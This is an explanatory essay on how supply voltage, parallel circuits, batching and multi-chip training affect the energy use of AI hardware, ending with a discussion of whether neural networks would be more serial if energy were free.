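A designer can make up for the lost speed with a second copy of the circuit. Two circuits at half speed do as much work per second as the original. Each switches half as often and uses 0.49 times as much energy per switch, so together they draw

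2 × ½ × 0.49 = 0.49

of the original power. The same work gets done in the same time for about half the energy.

Anantha Chandrakasan, Samuel Sheng and Robert Brodersen of the University of California, Berkeley, demonstrated this in 1992. Their test circuit added two numbers and compared the sum with a third. It ran from 5 volts, and lowering the supply to 2.9 volts doubled the time it needed. They designed one version with two copies of the circuit, each at half speed. Another version used pipelining, which works like an assembly line: while the comparator handles one sum, the adder is already working on the next. Each stage then has a whole clock cycle for half the work, so it too can run at 2.9 volts. A last version combined the two methods. All four designs did the same amount of work per second:

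| Design | Supply voltage | Chip area | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pipelined | 2.9 | 1.3 | 0.39 |
| Two parallel copies | 2.9 | 3.4 | 0.36 |
| Parallel and pipelined | 2.0 | 3.7 | 0.20 |

Two copies with no extra wiring would have used 0.34 of the original power. The parallel version uses 0.36 because it needs wiring to share out the inputs and collect the results. Vesterbacka's lecture slides, *Low Power Electronics*, give its capacitance as 2.15 times the original's, so its power is 2.15 × 0.58² × ½ = 0.36 of the original. The pipelined version saves almost as much power with far less extra area, because it adds only small registers to hold the numbers between stages.

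Modern processors apply the same principle while they run, lowering voltage and clock speed together. Makin and Maliakkal cite tests at a supercomputing centre in which capping GPUs at 90% of their peak power reduced energy use by 12–15% and lengthened training by only 3%. Those figures aren't quite consistent, since using 90% of the power for 103% of the time would save about 7%. Still, energy fell by more than speed, as the voltage argument predicts.

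### Why chip makers turned to many cores

For about three decades chip makers could raise clock speeds without raising power. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when every dimension of a transistor shrinks by the same factor and the voltage shrinks with it. Suppose the factor is 0.7, a typical step between generations. The capacitance falls to 0.7 and V² to 0.49, so the energy per switch falls to 0.34. Each transistor switches 1.4 times as fast, and twice as many fit in the same area. The power released per unit of area, or power density, becomes

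2 × 0.34 × 1.4 ≈ 1

times what it was. Each generation could therefore do almost three times as much switching per second without getting harder to cool. Engineers call this Dennard scaling.

It ended in the mid-2000s because the voltage could not keep falling. A lower supply voltage slows a circuit unless the transistors' threshold voltage falls too, but a transistor with a low threshold never switches off completely, so a little current always leaks through it. According to Pedram's *Power Minimization in IC Design*, leakage grows tenfold for every 80 to 100 millivolts taken off the threshold, so cutting it from 0.3 volts to 0.1 would multiply leakage by 100 to about 300. Pedram put the practical minimum for the threshold at about 0.3 volts at room temperature, and for the supply at two to three times the threshold, or 0.6 to 0.9 volts. Most processors today run in or near that range.

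With the voltage stuck, the sum changes. The energy per switch falls only to 0.7 with each generation, so a chip with twice the transistors and a clock 1.4 times as fast releases

2 × 0.7 × 1.4 ≈ 2

times as much heat per unit of area. The National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) describes how shrinking had once kept the power of computer systems roughly constant, and how the difficulty of lowering the voltage made the problem worse. Intel dropped the planned successor to its Pentium 4 processor in 2004 because of its power consumption. Clock speeds have risen only slowly since. Designers could still fit more transistors on a chip but could not run them all at full speed at once, a predicament known as dark silicon.

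Chip makers used the extra transistors for more cores, which are complete processors sharing one chip. Over the normal operating range, a chip's clock speed is roughly proportional to its voltage, so its power is roughly proportional to the cube of its clock speed. Raising the clock speed of a single core by 20% would take about 1.73 times the power (1.2³). Two cores with clocks 20% slower than the original would together take about 1.02 times the power (2 × 0.8³) and could do 1.6 times the work.

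IBM took the idea further in its Blue Gene supercomputers, a case study in *Practical Strategies for Power Efficient Computing Technologies*. The first model grew to 65,536 processor chips running at 700 megahertz, when fast desktop processors ran at more than 3 gigahertz.

Energy was therefore the reason for the move to parallel cores, but the aim was speed. According to Horowitz, the end of voltage scaling made power, rather than the number of transistors, the main limit on computing performance. Makers generally used parallel cores to get more work from the power that a chip could safely release, rather than to do the same work with less power.

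### Where the saving stops

Even if two slow circuits use half the energy of one fast one, a thousand very slow ones would not bring energy use close to zero, because lowering the voltage below the threshold slows a circuit drastically and every added circuit leaks current.

A simple model combines the two effects. In the model, leakage in the 1-volt circuit from before uses 2% as much energy as switching. More and more copies then replace that circuit, each just fast enough for the group to match the original, and leakage grows with the number of circuits and with the voltage. The energies below are percentages of the original circuit's switching energy.

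| Circuits | Supply voltage | Switching | Leakage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 100 | 2 | 102 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 51.8 | 2.9 | 54.7 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 31.6 | 4.5 | 36.1 |
| 8 | 0.47 | 22.1 | 7.5 | 29.6 |
| 16 | 0.41 | 17.0 | 13.2 | 30.2 |
| 32 | 0.38 | 14.1 | 24.1 | 38.2 |

Going from one circuit to two saves almost half the energy, and going from four to eight saves less than a fifth. Beyond about a dozen circuits, the total rises again. Even without leakage, the switching energy could not fall below 9%, the square of the threshold voltage.

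Real circuits behave similarly, although the formula for speed becomes unreliable close to the threshold voltage. Gonzalez, Gordon and Horowitz (1997), in *Supply and Threshold Voltage Scaling for Low Power CMOS*, calculated that the circuits of their day would be most efficient at less than 0.5 volts. Later estimates for smaller transistors put the lowest-energy voltage at about 0.35 to 0.45 volts. One radio chip used 620 parallel circuits at 0.4 volts to process 500 million samples a second.

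Leakage is a problem mostly for circuits that are often idle. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* estimates that a transistor leaks about a millionth of a picojoule in the time it takes to switch, while switching a small logic gate uses at least 100 times as much. A transistor that is always switching therefore loses very little energy to leakage, but one that switches once in every hundred such intervals leaks about as much energy as it uses to switch.

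Slowing a circuit to lower its voltage also saves less than it did in 1992, when chips ran at 5 volts. For a circuit that starts at 0.8 volts with a threshold of 0.3, halving the speed lets the supply fall to about 0.61 volts. That saves 42% of the switching energy before any overhead, compared with 66% for the Berkeley circuit. Low voltages also make circuits less predictable. Pedram notes that at a supply of 1 volt, a fluctuation of 0.15 volts either way can change a circuit's delay threefold.

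Parallel circuits need more silicon, which costs money. The Berkeley team's parallel design used 64% less power but took up 3.4 times the area. A buyer of AI chips faces the same trade-off. Suppose a GPU costs $30,000, draws 1 kilowatt and runs constantly for five years. At an illustrative price of $80 per megawatt-hour, its electricity costs about $3,500. Buying two such GPUs and running both at half speed might halve the energy used for the same work, which would save about $1,750 but cost another $30,000. As long as chips cost that much more than the energy they use, running them fast is cheaper. An owner who can get more chips but no more power might do better to run more of them slowly.

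Some work also can't be split. Suppose a tenth of a job must be done in sequence, and 16 circuits each run at a sixteenth of the original speed. The nine tenths that can be shared takes as long as before, but the rest takes 16 times as long, so the whole job takes 0.9 + 1.6, or 2.5 times as long. Running the circuits faster would recover the lost time, but it requires a higher voltage, which loses part of the energy saving. Ordinary software contains many steps that must be done in sequence. Lecture slides from Simon Fraser University attribute the slower growth in processor performance since 2011, about 12% a year, to the limited parallelism in programs, and put recent growth at 3–4% a year. Neural networks are less affected, since all the multiplications in a layer can happen at once.

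The voltage argument applies only to the circuits that compute. Two slow circuits need the same weights from main memory (DRAM) as one fast one, and reading them takes the same energy. If arithmetic and on-chip wiring use half of the total energy and DRAM uses the other half, halving the energy for arithmetic and wiring saves only a quarter of the total.

### How fast AI chips are improving

The table lists Nvidia's ratings for its main data-centre GPUs. The ratings are all for 16-bit numbers, so they leave out the gains from using shorter ones.

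| GPU | Announced | Rated power (watts) | Peak multiply-accumulates per second (trillions) | Picojoules per multiply-accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 400 | 156 | 2.6 |
| H100 | 2022 | 700 | 495 | 1.4 |
| B200 | 2024 | 1,000 | 1,125 | 0.89 |

That is a rise from 0.39 trillion to 1.1 trillion operations per joule, or a doubling about every two and a half years. Makin and Maliakkal give the same historical rate for computing hardware. The B200 remains a common point of comparison, and King and Leleu chose this GPU for their 2026 estimates.

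Chip makers' claims are often higher. Makin and Maliakkal report that Nvidia claimed three times as much performance per watt for the H100 as for the A100. They attribute the gain to smaller transistors, more matrix circuits, control of voltage and clock speed, and support for 8-bit numbers. At equal precision, the chips' ratings show a gain of only 1.8 times. Comparing 8-bit operations on the H100 with 16-bit operations on the A100 gives 3.6 times. Other makers report similar gains between generations, including up to 1.9 times for AMD's MI300X over its MI250X.

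The Green500 list ranks supercomputers by their measured operations per joule on a standard test, which uses 64-bit numbers and counts each multiplication and each addition separately. In 2012 Shekhar Borkar of Intel told an industry conference that a machine capable of a trillion operations a second needed about 3.5 kilowatts, or 3,500 picojoules per operation, as EE Journal (2012) reported. He said that a machine a million times faster would be practical only at about 20 picojoules per operation. In 2022 Frontier, an American supercomputer built from AMD GPUs, topped the list with 62.68 billion operations per joule, or 16 picojoules per operation.

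That 200-fold improvement in a decade is overstated because it compares a typical machine with the best one in the world. The most efficient supercomputers of 2012, IBM's Blue Gene/Q machines, performed about 2 billion operations per joule. The improvement over those machines is about 30-fold, a doubling every two years.

AI chips in daily use fall short of their ratings, which assume that every arithmetic circuit is always busy. Makin and Maliakkal report that GPUs in large data centres are busy 30–50% of the time on average and spend much of the rest waiting for data or for one another. A B200 that drew full power while its arithmetic circuits worked 40% of the time would use 2.2 picojoules per multiply-accumulate, more than an H100 uses at its rated performance.

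## How batching and many chips change the energy a network uses

Much of the time a GPU spends waiting, it is waiting for the network's weights to load from main memory. With a single input, the chip uses each weight once and discards it to make room for the next, so most of the energy goes to reading weights from main memory. Batching spreads that energy over many inputs, though users may wait longer for their answers.

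### Fetching the weights of a brain-sized network

The figure of almost 3,000 joules that *Brain Efficiency* gives for moving a brain-sized network's weights once comes from a short calculation. The essay assumes about 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses that store 5 bits each, or 10¹⁵ bits in all. It puts the energy needed to move one bit along a wire at about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per nanometre, for a reasonably reliable signal at 1 volt. The distance from main memory is 3 centimetres, or 3 × 10⁷ nanometres, so one step in which the network uses every weight takes

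10¹⁵ × 10⁻¹⁹ × 3 × 10⁷ = 3,000 joules.

At 100 steps a second, that comes to 300 kilowatts, or 15,000 times the brain's 20 watts.

The estimate could be too low or too high. It may be too low because it counts only the energy used to send data over the wire, at 3 picojoules per bit. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a model of how GPUs use energy, gives 13.1 picojoules per bit for an A100, of which 4.6 goes to the memory itself and the rest to moving the data through the chip. At that rate a step would take 13,000 joules. The estimate may be too high because it assumes that every weight matters at every step, while the essay itself says a synapse receives a signal only about once every two seconds. A machine that fetched only the weights it needed would move 200 times fewer bits and, at 3 picojoules per bit, draw about 1.5 kilowatts, although reading scattered weights takes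 more energy per bit than reading them in long blocks.

A brain only has to send each neuron's output, because the weights stay in the synapses. The essay assumes roughly 10,000 connections per neuron, which gives 20 billion neurons, about as many as the human cortex has. Sending one bit from each over the same 3 centimetres would take about 0.06 joules a step, or 6 watts at 100 steps a second.

### Sharing each read among many users

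A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each new token takes another pass through the network and another read of the weights. A server that handles 100 conversations together can use each read for 100 tokens.

Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, a review of what AI hardware could still learn from brains, describes the effect with a simple formula. If b is the number of requests in the batch, the energy per token is

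E(b) = (mb + k) / b = m + k/b

where k is the energy that a step uses however many requests there are, and m is the energy that each request adds. Reading the weights belongs to k. The arithmetic belongs to m, and so does reading the conversation's cache, the stored intermediate results that let the model continue a text without reprocessing all of it. Users can share the weights but not their caches.

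Measurements by Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, supply values for m and k. They ran Qwen 3 32B, a model with 32 billion weights, on one B200 GPU and gave it ordinary conversations. It used 0.209 joules per token with a batch of 128 and 0.151 joules with a batch of 512. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

k × (1/128 − 1/512) = 0.058

so k is about 9.9 joules and m about 0.13.

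| Batch size | Joules per token | Share due to k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 99% |
| 8 | 1.37 | 90% |
| 32 | 0.44 | 70% |
| 128 (measured) | 0.209 | 37% |
| 512 (measured) | 0.151 | 13% |

Two measurements always fit a formula with two unknowns, so this fit doesn't test the formula. The figures for small batches are extrapolations. The size of k is still plausible. Reading 32 billion 16-bit weights takes 2.6 joules at 5 picojoules per bit and 6.7 joules at the A100's 13.1. Most of the rest of k probably comes from static power, which a chip draws whether or not it is doing useful work.

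Small batches also waste arithmetic. A GPU multiplies in blocks of fixed width, and when a batch is too narrow to fill a block, the chip pads it with zeros. Karfakis and colleagues found that an A100 writing text with Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, performed up to 64 times as many multiplications as the job needed. The padding and the memory traffic it caused used up to a fifth of the energy that varies with the chip's activity. The padding did not slow the run, because the chip was already waiting for main memory.

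### How much batching saves, and how much delay it adds

Olin-Ammentorp plotted energy against batch size for 12 language models on H100 or B200 GPUs, using public data from ML.ENERGY, a measurement project at the University of Michigan. In every model, energy per token fell with batch size as long as reading weights used most of the energy, then levelled off. Beyond that point, larger batches only made each user wait longer for the next token.

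*The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures energy by running the kind of software that commercial services use, submitting all the requests at once and counting only the period when the batch is full. A real service has quiet hours with half-empty batches, so its energy per token is likely to be higher. The figures also cover only the GPUs, which account for 50–70% of a data centre's power.

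The 2026 study extended the measurements to 46 models and 1,858 configurations. Larger batches cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five. Qwen 3 Coder, a 30-billion-weight programming model, came close to its minimum energy per token at a batch of about 512 on one B200. DeepSeek R1, a much larger model on eight B200s, was still becoming more efficient at the largest batch that fitted in memory.

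The B200's rated power sets a rough minimum for the delay between tokens. With 128 requests at 0.209 joules each, a step uses about 27 joules, which takes at least 27 milliseconds at 1,000 watts. With 512 requests, it uses 77 joules and takes at least 77 milliseconds. Quadrupling the batch saves 28% of the energy per token but almost triples the minimum delay. At 77 milliseconds, a user gets 13 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. Chung, Liu and colleagues point out that the delay doesn't bother a person chatting as long as the text stays ahead of their reading, but a programmer waiting for a complete piece of code notices all of it.

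Memory also limits the batch size, because each conversation needs room for its cache. When Qwen 3 32B answered graduate-level science questions by reasoning at length, its answers averaged 7,035 tokens, compared with 627 in conversation. The longer caches cut the largest possible batch from 512 to 128. Each token then took 0.312 joules instead of 0.151, and each answer took 2,192 joules instead of 95. Longer answers account for most of that 23-fold difference, and the higher energy per token accounts for about a factor of two.

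For this reason, a smaller network can use more energy than a larger one. Phi-3 Mini has 3.8 billion weights and Phi-3 Small has 7 billion, but Mini's cache takes up three times as much memory. On an A100, Mini therefore could not run batches as large as Small's, and Small could use less energy.

Whether shorter numbers save energy also depends on batch size. Chung and colleagues compared 8-bit and 16-bit versions of the same models. With batches of 8 to 16, the 8-bit version used more energy in all seven comparisons, by a median of 30%. This is because converting between number formats adds work, and at these batch sizes the chip has too little multiplication to do. With batches of 65 to 256, the 8-bit version used less energy in 11 of 12 comparisons, by a median of 11%.

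A brain can't batch, but it holds far more data than any one AI chip. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that its synapses hold 59 to 590 terabytes, while the largest memory among the 170 AI processors he surveyed was 288 gigabytes. In his view, GPUs can approach the brain's energy use per word only because they batch. The Qwen example supports this view, since by the formula a B200 serving one person would use about 66 times as much energy per token as one serving 512 people.

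### Splitting a network over several chips

Tensor parallelism, the usual way to run a large network on several chips, gives each chip a slice of every layer, so the chips must exchange results at every layer and wait for the slowest one.

Adding chips while keeping the batch size constant generally increases energy use. When Chung and colleagues added B200s this way, energy per token rose in every case, and users waited less in 81% of cases. With H100s, energy per token rose in 93% of cases, and the wait always fell. Each chip had less work to do but still drew static power.

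Extra chips can still save energy if their memory allows a larger batch. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, nearly fills the 80 gigabytes of an H100, which leaves room for a batch of only 64. Two H100s can run a batch of 2,048, and their minimum energy per token was 68% lower than that of one H100. A single B200 has 180 gigabytes and can run the model with a batch of 3,072, so a second B200 only added overhead.

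Batch size can affect energy use more than the age of the chip. When Chung and colleagues allowed at most 50 milliseconds between tokens, two H100s ran one version of Qwen 3 with 53% less energy than a single newer B200. The H100s could meet that limit with a batch of 128, while the B200 could meet it only with a batch of 64.

Karfakis and colleagues used their model to estimate which hardware improvements would save the most energy. The model's estimates were within about 3–7% of measured energy on A100s, but the upgrades are hypothetical. The researchers simulated 144 GPUs running DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, with at least 15 tokens a second for each user. Doubling the speed of matrix arithmetic saved at most 6% of the energy if the operator changed nothing else, but 31% if the operator also chose new settings, because faster arithmetic allowed larger batches within the same time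 limit.

### Training on many chips

In training, a chip already uses each weight many times per read, since it can process all the tokens of a known text at once. People usually add chips to make training faster.

Each training step adjusts the weights using the gradient, a list of how the error on a batch of examples would change if each weight changed slightly. With data parallelism, every chip holds a full copy of the network and works on its own share of the batch. The chips average their gradients at the end of the step so all the copies stay identical.

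Suppose one chip can handle 256 images per step. Four chips can either take 256 images each, for a total batch of 1,024, or divide the original 256 among them. The first option keeps each chip as busy as before and needs a quarter as many steps to process the data. The second keeps the training procedure the same but gives each chip only 64 images, so each chip spends more of its time on overhead.

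### The critical batch size

The first option works only while a larger batch gives a better step. The gradient from a single example is noisy, and averaging over more examples makes it more accurate. Around a certain size, called the critical batch size, the gradient becomes accurate enough that further examples add almost nothing.

*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish et al., 2018) predicts how batch size affects the training needed to reach a given quality. If B is the batch size and B_c the critical batch size, the number of steps is proportional to 1 + B_c/B, and the number of examples processed is proportional to 1 + B/B_c. The table gives both as multiples of their smallest possible values.

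| Batch size ÷ critical batch size | Steps | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

If every example takes the same energy, the last column also shows the energy. Raising the batch size from a tenth of the critical size to the critical size makes the run 5.5 times shorter and uses 1.8 times as much energy. Another tenfold increase makes the run only 1.8 times shorter and uses 5.5 times as much energy. There is no sharp threshold, and the choice of batch size depends on how much a faster result is worth.

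McCandlish and colleagues showed that noise in the gradient predicts the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten. That size ranged from 20, for a small network that compresses pictures of house numbers, to more than 10 million. OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018), which announced the work, concluded that harder tasks have noisier gradients and would let developers use ever larger batches.

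Later measurements confirm that the limit exists but cast doubt on the usual formula for estimating it from noise. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes experiments that measured the critical batch size of language models directly. It started small, grew rapidly during training and then levelled off, and the noise formula could underestimate it by orders of magnitude. *OpenGNS* (2026) reports that the noise depends mainly on how far training has progressed, and hardly on the size of the network. If so, a larger network doesn't by itself justify a larger batch.

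A developer can take advantage of this growth by starting with a small batch and enlarging it as training proceeds. The Allen Institute for AI tried this on a language model with a billion weights, and *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) reports that the model reached a slightly better result than the original run in 43% fewer steps. Taking fewer steps saves time, but it saves energy only if the chips process fewer examples in total or work more efficiently.

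### What parallel training costs in practice

Huber, Kieckhefen and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training*, measured the energy used by data-parallel training on 1 to 256 GPUs. They trained ResNet50, which recognises objects in photographs, and FourCastNet, which forecasts the weather. Their energy figures include processors and memory as well as GPUs.

When training ResNet50, each A100 processed 256 images per step, however many GPUs were used. Going from one GPU to 256 raised the GPUs' energy use by 15%, from 17.6 to 20.3 kilowatt-hours. The network's error rate stayed at about 28% up to 32 GPUs, a total batch of 8,192 images, and then climbed to 42% at 256 GPUs. Every run made 100 passes through the data, so the 20.3 kilowatt-hours doesn't include any extra training to bring the 256-GPU network's error rate down to that of the others. That training,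 if it worked, would have used more energy.

In one case in the same experiment, adding chips saved energy. The first few GPUs shared one server, whose ordinary processors ran at full capacity even when only one GPU was working. Going from one GPU to four shortened the run and cut the processors' energy from 18.9 to 6.7 kilowatt-hours. The GPUs' energy rose by far less than that.

FourCastNet lost efficiency much sooner. The table gives four of the A100 runs, grouped in two pairs. The total batch is the same within each pair, so the chips divide a fixed amount of work per step.

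| Total batch | GPUs | Hours | GPU-hours | Kilowatt-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 140 | 560 | 121 |
| 16 | 16 | 43 | 693 | 145 |
| 64 | 16 | 41 | 651 | 136 |
| 64 | 64 | 16 | 1,034 | 195 |

In the second pair, four times as many GPUs finished the job 2.5 times as fast but used 43% more energy. Forecast quality stayed about the same. H100s finished equivalent runs in 25–30% less time than A100s, but energy use differed by less than 5% because the H100s drew more power.

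Tensor parallelism can be far worse. Seal, Alam and colleagues (2025), in *A Parallel Alternative for Energy-Efficient Neural Network Training and Inferencing*, trained a two-layer network with 537 million weights on the Frontier supercomputer. Training took 453 passes through the data however they split the network. It used 82 kilojoules on 8 GPUs and 3,114 kilojoules on 256 GPUs, or 38 times as much energy on 32 times as many GPUs. Unless each GPU drew more power, training also took longer on the larger number of GPUs.

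Seal and colleagues proposed compressing the numbers that chips send one another, which cut energy use by about half on 256 GPUs. Nearly all of the saving came because the compressed network needed only 232 passes, as each pass took slightly more energy than before. Their network was tiny by current standards and learned from artificial data, and they warn that other designs may not see the same gains.

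### Moving bits between chips, and waiting for them

The energy that parallel training wastes could come from sending data or from waiting for it. Estimates of the energy needed to send data vary widely. Karfakis and colleagues use 8 picojoules per bit for the link between two A100s. *Photonic Fabric Platform for AI Accelerators* (2025), which proposes replacing electrical links with optical ones, assumes 50 picojoules per bit for links inside a server, 65 for each network adapter and 35 for each switch, so a bit that passes through an adapter, three switches and another adapter would take 235 picojoules.

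Even at 235 picojoules per bit, sending data takes little energy for ResNet50. The network has about 25.6 million weights. If each gradient value has 32 bits and travels about twice during averaging, a GPU sends about 1.6 billion bits per step, which takes 0.4 joules. Based on figures from Huber and colleagues, the GPU uses about 127 joules to process its 256 images. Sending the data therefore uses less than half a percent of the energy, too little to explain the 15% rise. Huber and colleagues found that energy use grew roughly in line with GPU-hours, which suggests that the extra energy went to chips that were switched on but waiting.

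Seal and colleagues assume that a Frontier GPU draws about 560 watts when it computes and 90 when it waits for data. At those rates, a run in which every chip waits for as long as it computes would use about 16% more energy than one with no waiting. *GreenGNN* (2026) reports a larger effect in training networks that analyse graphs, such as social networks. The chips often need data from other machines, and most of the system's energy went to stalled GPUs and the overhead of starting each request. Overlapping the transfers with computation made training faster but did not reduce the amount of data the chips had to fetch.

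Cerebras builds a processor from an entire silicon wafer, so signals can travel farther without leaving the chip. *The xPU-athalon* (2026) reports that this processor used 34,454 times less energy per byte than an H100 system to send data 161 millimetres. That ratio is hard to trust because the paper's formula divides power by time, whereas energy is power multiplied by time.

### Which kinds of parallelism save energy

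Batching saves energy by spreading overhead across many requests. Adding chips saves energy for the same reason when it makes room for a larger batch or shortens the time that a server's other parts run. Data parallelism well below the critical batch size mostly saves time, since the chips do nearly the same total work in fewer hours. It uses more energy once the batch is so large that extra examples no longer improve the gradient, or each chip's share is so small that the chip spends its time waiting. Tensor parallelism at a fixed batch size usually uses more energy from the first added chip, but operators accept this when a network doesn't fit on one chip or users want faster replies.

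## Whether neural networks would be parallel if energy were free

Operators already accept higher energy use to get faster replies, so neural networks would still be somewhat parallel even if electricity were free and unlimited. How parallel they would be depends on whether a few very fast circuits, working through many steps in sequence, could do what a neural network does. People have argued about this mainly in online essays and their comments, while experiments have tested how many successive steps a network needs.

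### The case for serial machines

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that brains are parallel because neurons are slow. A serial processor that performs 1,000 operations a second can simulate 1,000 processors that each perform one operation a second. The slow processors cannot always simulate the fast one, because some steps need the result of the step before. Yudkowsky gives the example of a word processor running on a computer that takes only 100 steps a second. The computer might need a billion cores to keep up, but that would not mean that word processing inherently takes so much work.

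Yudkowsky concludes that a skilled designer could build a mind as capable as a human's that uses fewer operations per second than the brain, which he says "a clear thinker should simply accept as obvious". He also cites the "100-step rule" from neuroscience, under which a brain can take no more than about 100 successive steps in the time it takes to perceive something.

Limiting the number of sequential steps can multiply the total work. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, and its database records only each person's direct boss. Finding the person eight levels above Ann takes eight lookups, one after another. If there is time for only three rounds of lookups, the computer can first find every employee's boss's boss, then use those results to find everyone's superior four levels up, and then eight levels up. That takes 3,000 lookups instead of eight. Most of them are wasted, but there is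 no way to tell in advance which ones will be needed for Ann.

Yudkowsky's argument is about the number of operations, but fewer operations do not always use less energy. In the earlier voltage calculation, eight slow circuits used a little under a third as much energy as one fast circuit doing the same work. At that ratio, a serial method saves energy on arithmetic only if it needs less than about a third as many operations. The serial search for Ann's superior needs far fewer than that.

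A reader who posts as joshc objected that parallel computation is useful to AI for much the same reason as it is to animals. It lets an animal jump out of a tiger's way and a developer calculate a gradient sooner. It also requires more hardware, which for an animal means a bigger brain that needs more food and makes birth harder. A computer does not have to fit in a skull, so joshc saw no clear reason for AI to be less parallel than a brain. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and joshc counted 11 successive steps in each, or 1,056 in all. PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, has three times as many weights but only 118 layers, so nearly all of the extra size went into making the network wider.

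These figures show what developers have done with fast chips. They are weaker evidence about what a better algorithm could do, which is what Yudkowsky's claim was about.

### Fewer operations against longer wires

A commenter on the essay *Brain Efficiency* suggested that there might be an image-processing method that uses far fewer operations but takes 1,000 successive steps, and that evolution could not have found it because neurons are too slow. The commenter gave the example of calculating a sine. Getting the answer in two clock cycles requires a huge table of stored answers, while ten cycles allow a smaller table and 200 cycles require no table at all. Jacob Cannell, who wrote the essay, argues that serial computers have a problem that a count of operations leaves out.

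The example holds up, but only at high precision. For angles up to a quarter turn, measured in radians,

sin x ≈ x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880

is accurate enough for 16-bit numbers, and a computer can work it out in six successive multiplications, some of them followed by an addition. By Horowitz's energy figures for older chips, that takes about 28 picojoules in 32-bit arithmetic. A table for every 16-bit angle fills 131 kilobytes, and one read from an on-chip memory of that size takes somewhere between 5 and 50 picojoules. The two methods therefore use similar amounts of energy. With 32-bit angles the table grows to 17 gigabytes and has to sit in main memory, where a read takes 650 to 1,300 picojoules. The calculation needs only three or four more steps. Even with extra digits to limit rounding errors, it might take 150 picojoules.

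Cannell accepted that parallel algorithms tend to need somewhat more operations, but replied that standard comparisons assume every memory access takes the same energy and time, although a bigger memory has longer wires. On a flat chip, quadrupling the memory doubles the typical distance to a stored number, and so the energy and time needed to fetch it.

A serial computer that has to fetch data from all over a big memory spends a lot of energy and time moving it. At the essay's figure of 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre, sending a 16-bit number 10 centimetres takes 160 picojoules, about 500 times the energy of the multiply-accumulate that uses it. Light needs a third of a nanosecond to travel that far, so a machine that waits for each number before fetching the next can handle only about 3 billion a second, however fast its transistors are. *Brain Efficiency* puts the potential of a fully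 parallel device of the same size about 16 orders of magnitude higher, but that is not a realistic target because it would take a processor on every square nanometre.

Cannell's reply works against serial methods that read from all over a large memory, but not against those that keep only a few numbers, such as the sine calculation. An extreme example of the second kind is a puzzle that the cryptographer Ron Rivest published in 1999. Solving it requires squaring a number, dividing by a fixed 2,048-bit number, and repeating this with the remainder about 80 trillion times. Without the secret factors of the fixed number, nobody knows a shortcut or a way to share the squarings among many machines. Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved it in 2019 after running an ordinary desktop processor for about three and a half years. A machine limited to 100 steps a second would need 25,000 years,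 no matter how many processors it had.

The disagreement is therefore about how much memory thinking needs at each step. Cannell believes it needs a lot. He estimates that a person takes in about 10¹⁵ bits of experience over a lifetime, roughly as much as the synapses can store, and argues that a learning machine must at least be able to hold its history. If so, a small fast processor would spend nearly all its time and energy fetching data. The commenter suggested combining the two designs, with a big parallel processor for most of the work and a small, fast serial one for the few parts that depend on long chains of steps. Chatbots already do something similar when a neural network writes a program and an ordinary processor runs it.

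### How many successive steps a network needs

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models, in many sizes and shapes. How well a model predicted the next word depended largely on its number of weights and little on the balance between depth and width, except in very shallow networks. This suggests that developers can choose a shape that suits their hardware.

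Other kinds of learning benefit more from depth. In a 2025 paper, Kevin Wang and colleagues at Princeton trained simulated robots to reach a goal by trial and error. Networks in that field typically have two to five layers. Wang and colleagues used up to 1,024, and the robots' performance rose by a factor of 2 to 50, depending on the task. Making the networks wider helped less. A model's score on predicting the next word is an average over many easy cases and some hard ones, so Kaplan's result could hide a need for depth in the hard ones.

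Theory explains why such cases exist. A transformer passes every question through the same number of layers, so it takes as many successive steps on an easy sum as on a long proof. If the usual method for a problem needs more steps than that, the network has to find one that does more operations in each step, as the computer did when it had only three rounds to find Ann's superior. Computer scientists believe that for some problems any such method would need an unmanageable number of operations, but nobody has proved it.

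A language model can perform more successive steps by writing out its reasoning, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. Each token it writes becomes input to the next pass, so later passes can use the results of earlier ones. A model with GPT-3's 1,056 steps per pass performs about a million successive steps in writing 1,000 tokens. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved in 2024 that a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a logic circuit can solve, if it writes about as many steps as the circuit has gates. Without written steps, it can solve only problems that very shallow circuits can solve. When they trained small transformers on tasks such as repeated squaring, written steps greatly improved accuracy.

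Large models show a similar effect. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google gave PaLM a set of school maths problems. It solved about 18% of them when it answered directly and 57% when prompts led it to write out its reasoning. To check whether extra computation alone explained the gain, the researchers also had the model write a row of dots before its answer. The dots gave it additional passes but no intermediate results to build on. It did no better than when it answered directly, so the benefit came from using one step's result in the next.

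Running several lines of reasoning in parallel also helps. Another Google team had PaLM solve each problem 40 times and took the most common answer, which raised the score to 74%. This works well when a model can often find the right answer in one attempt but sometimes makes mistakes. Parsa Mirtaheri and colleagues showed in 2025 that it can fail badly on other problems. They asked models whether two points in a network were connected, which requires following a path of links. They proved that for some networks, one long chain of reasoning can do what would otherwise take exponentially many short ones, and their experiments with language models supported this.

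AI has therefore moved some way towards what Yudkowsky described. Developers now train models to reason at length before they answer, which adds many successive steps without adding layers. This uses more energy. Qwen 3 32B's long reasoned answers, for example, used 23 times as much as its conversational replies. If energy were free, language models would probably be more serial, because developers could let them reason for longer.

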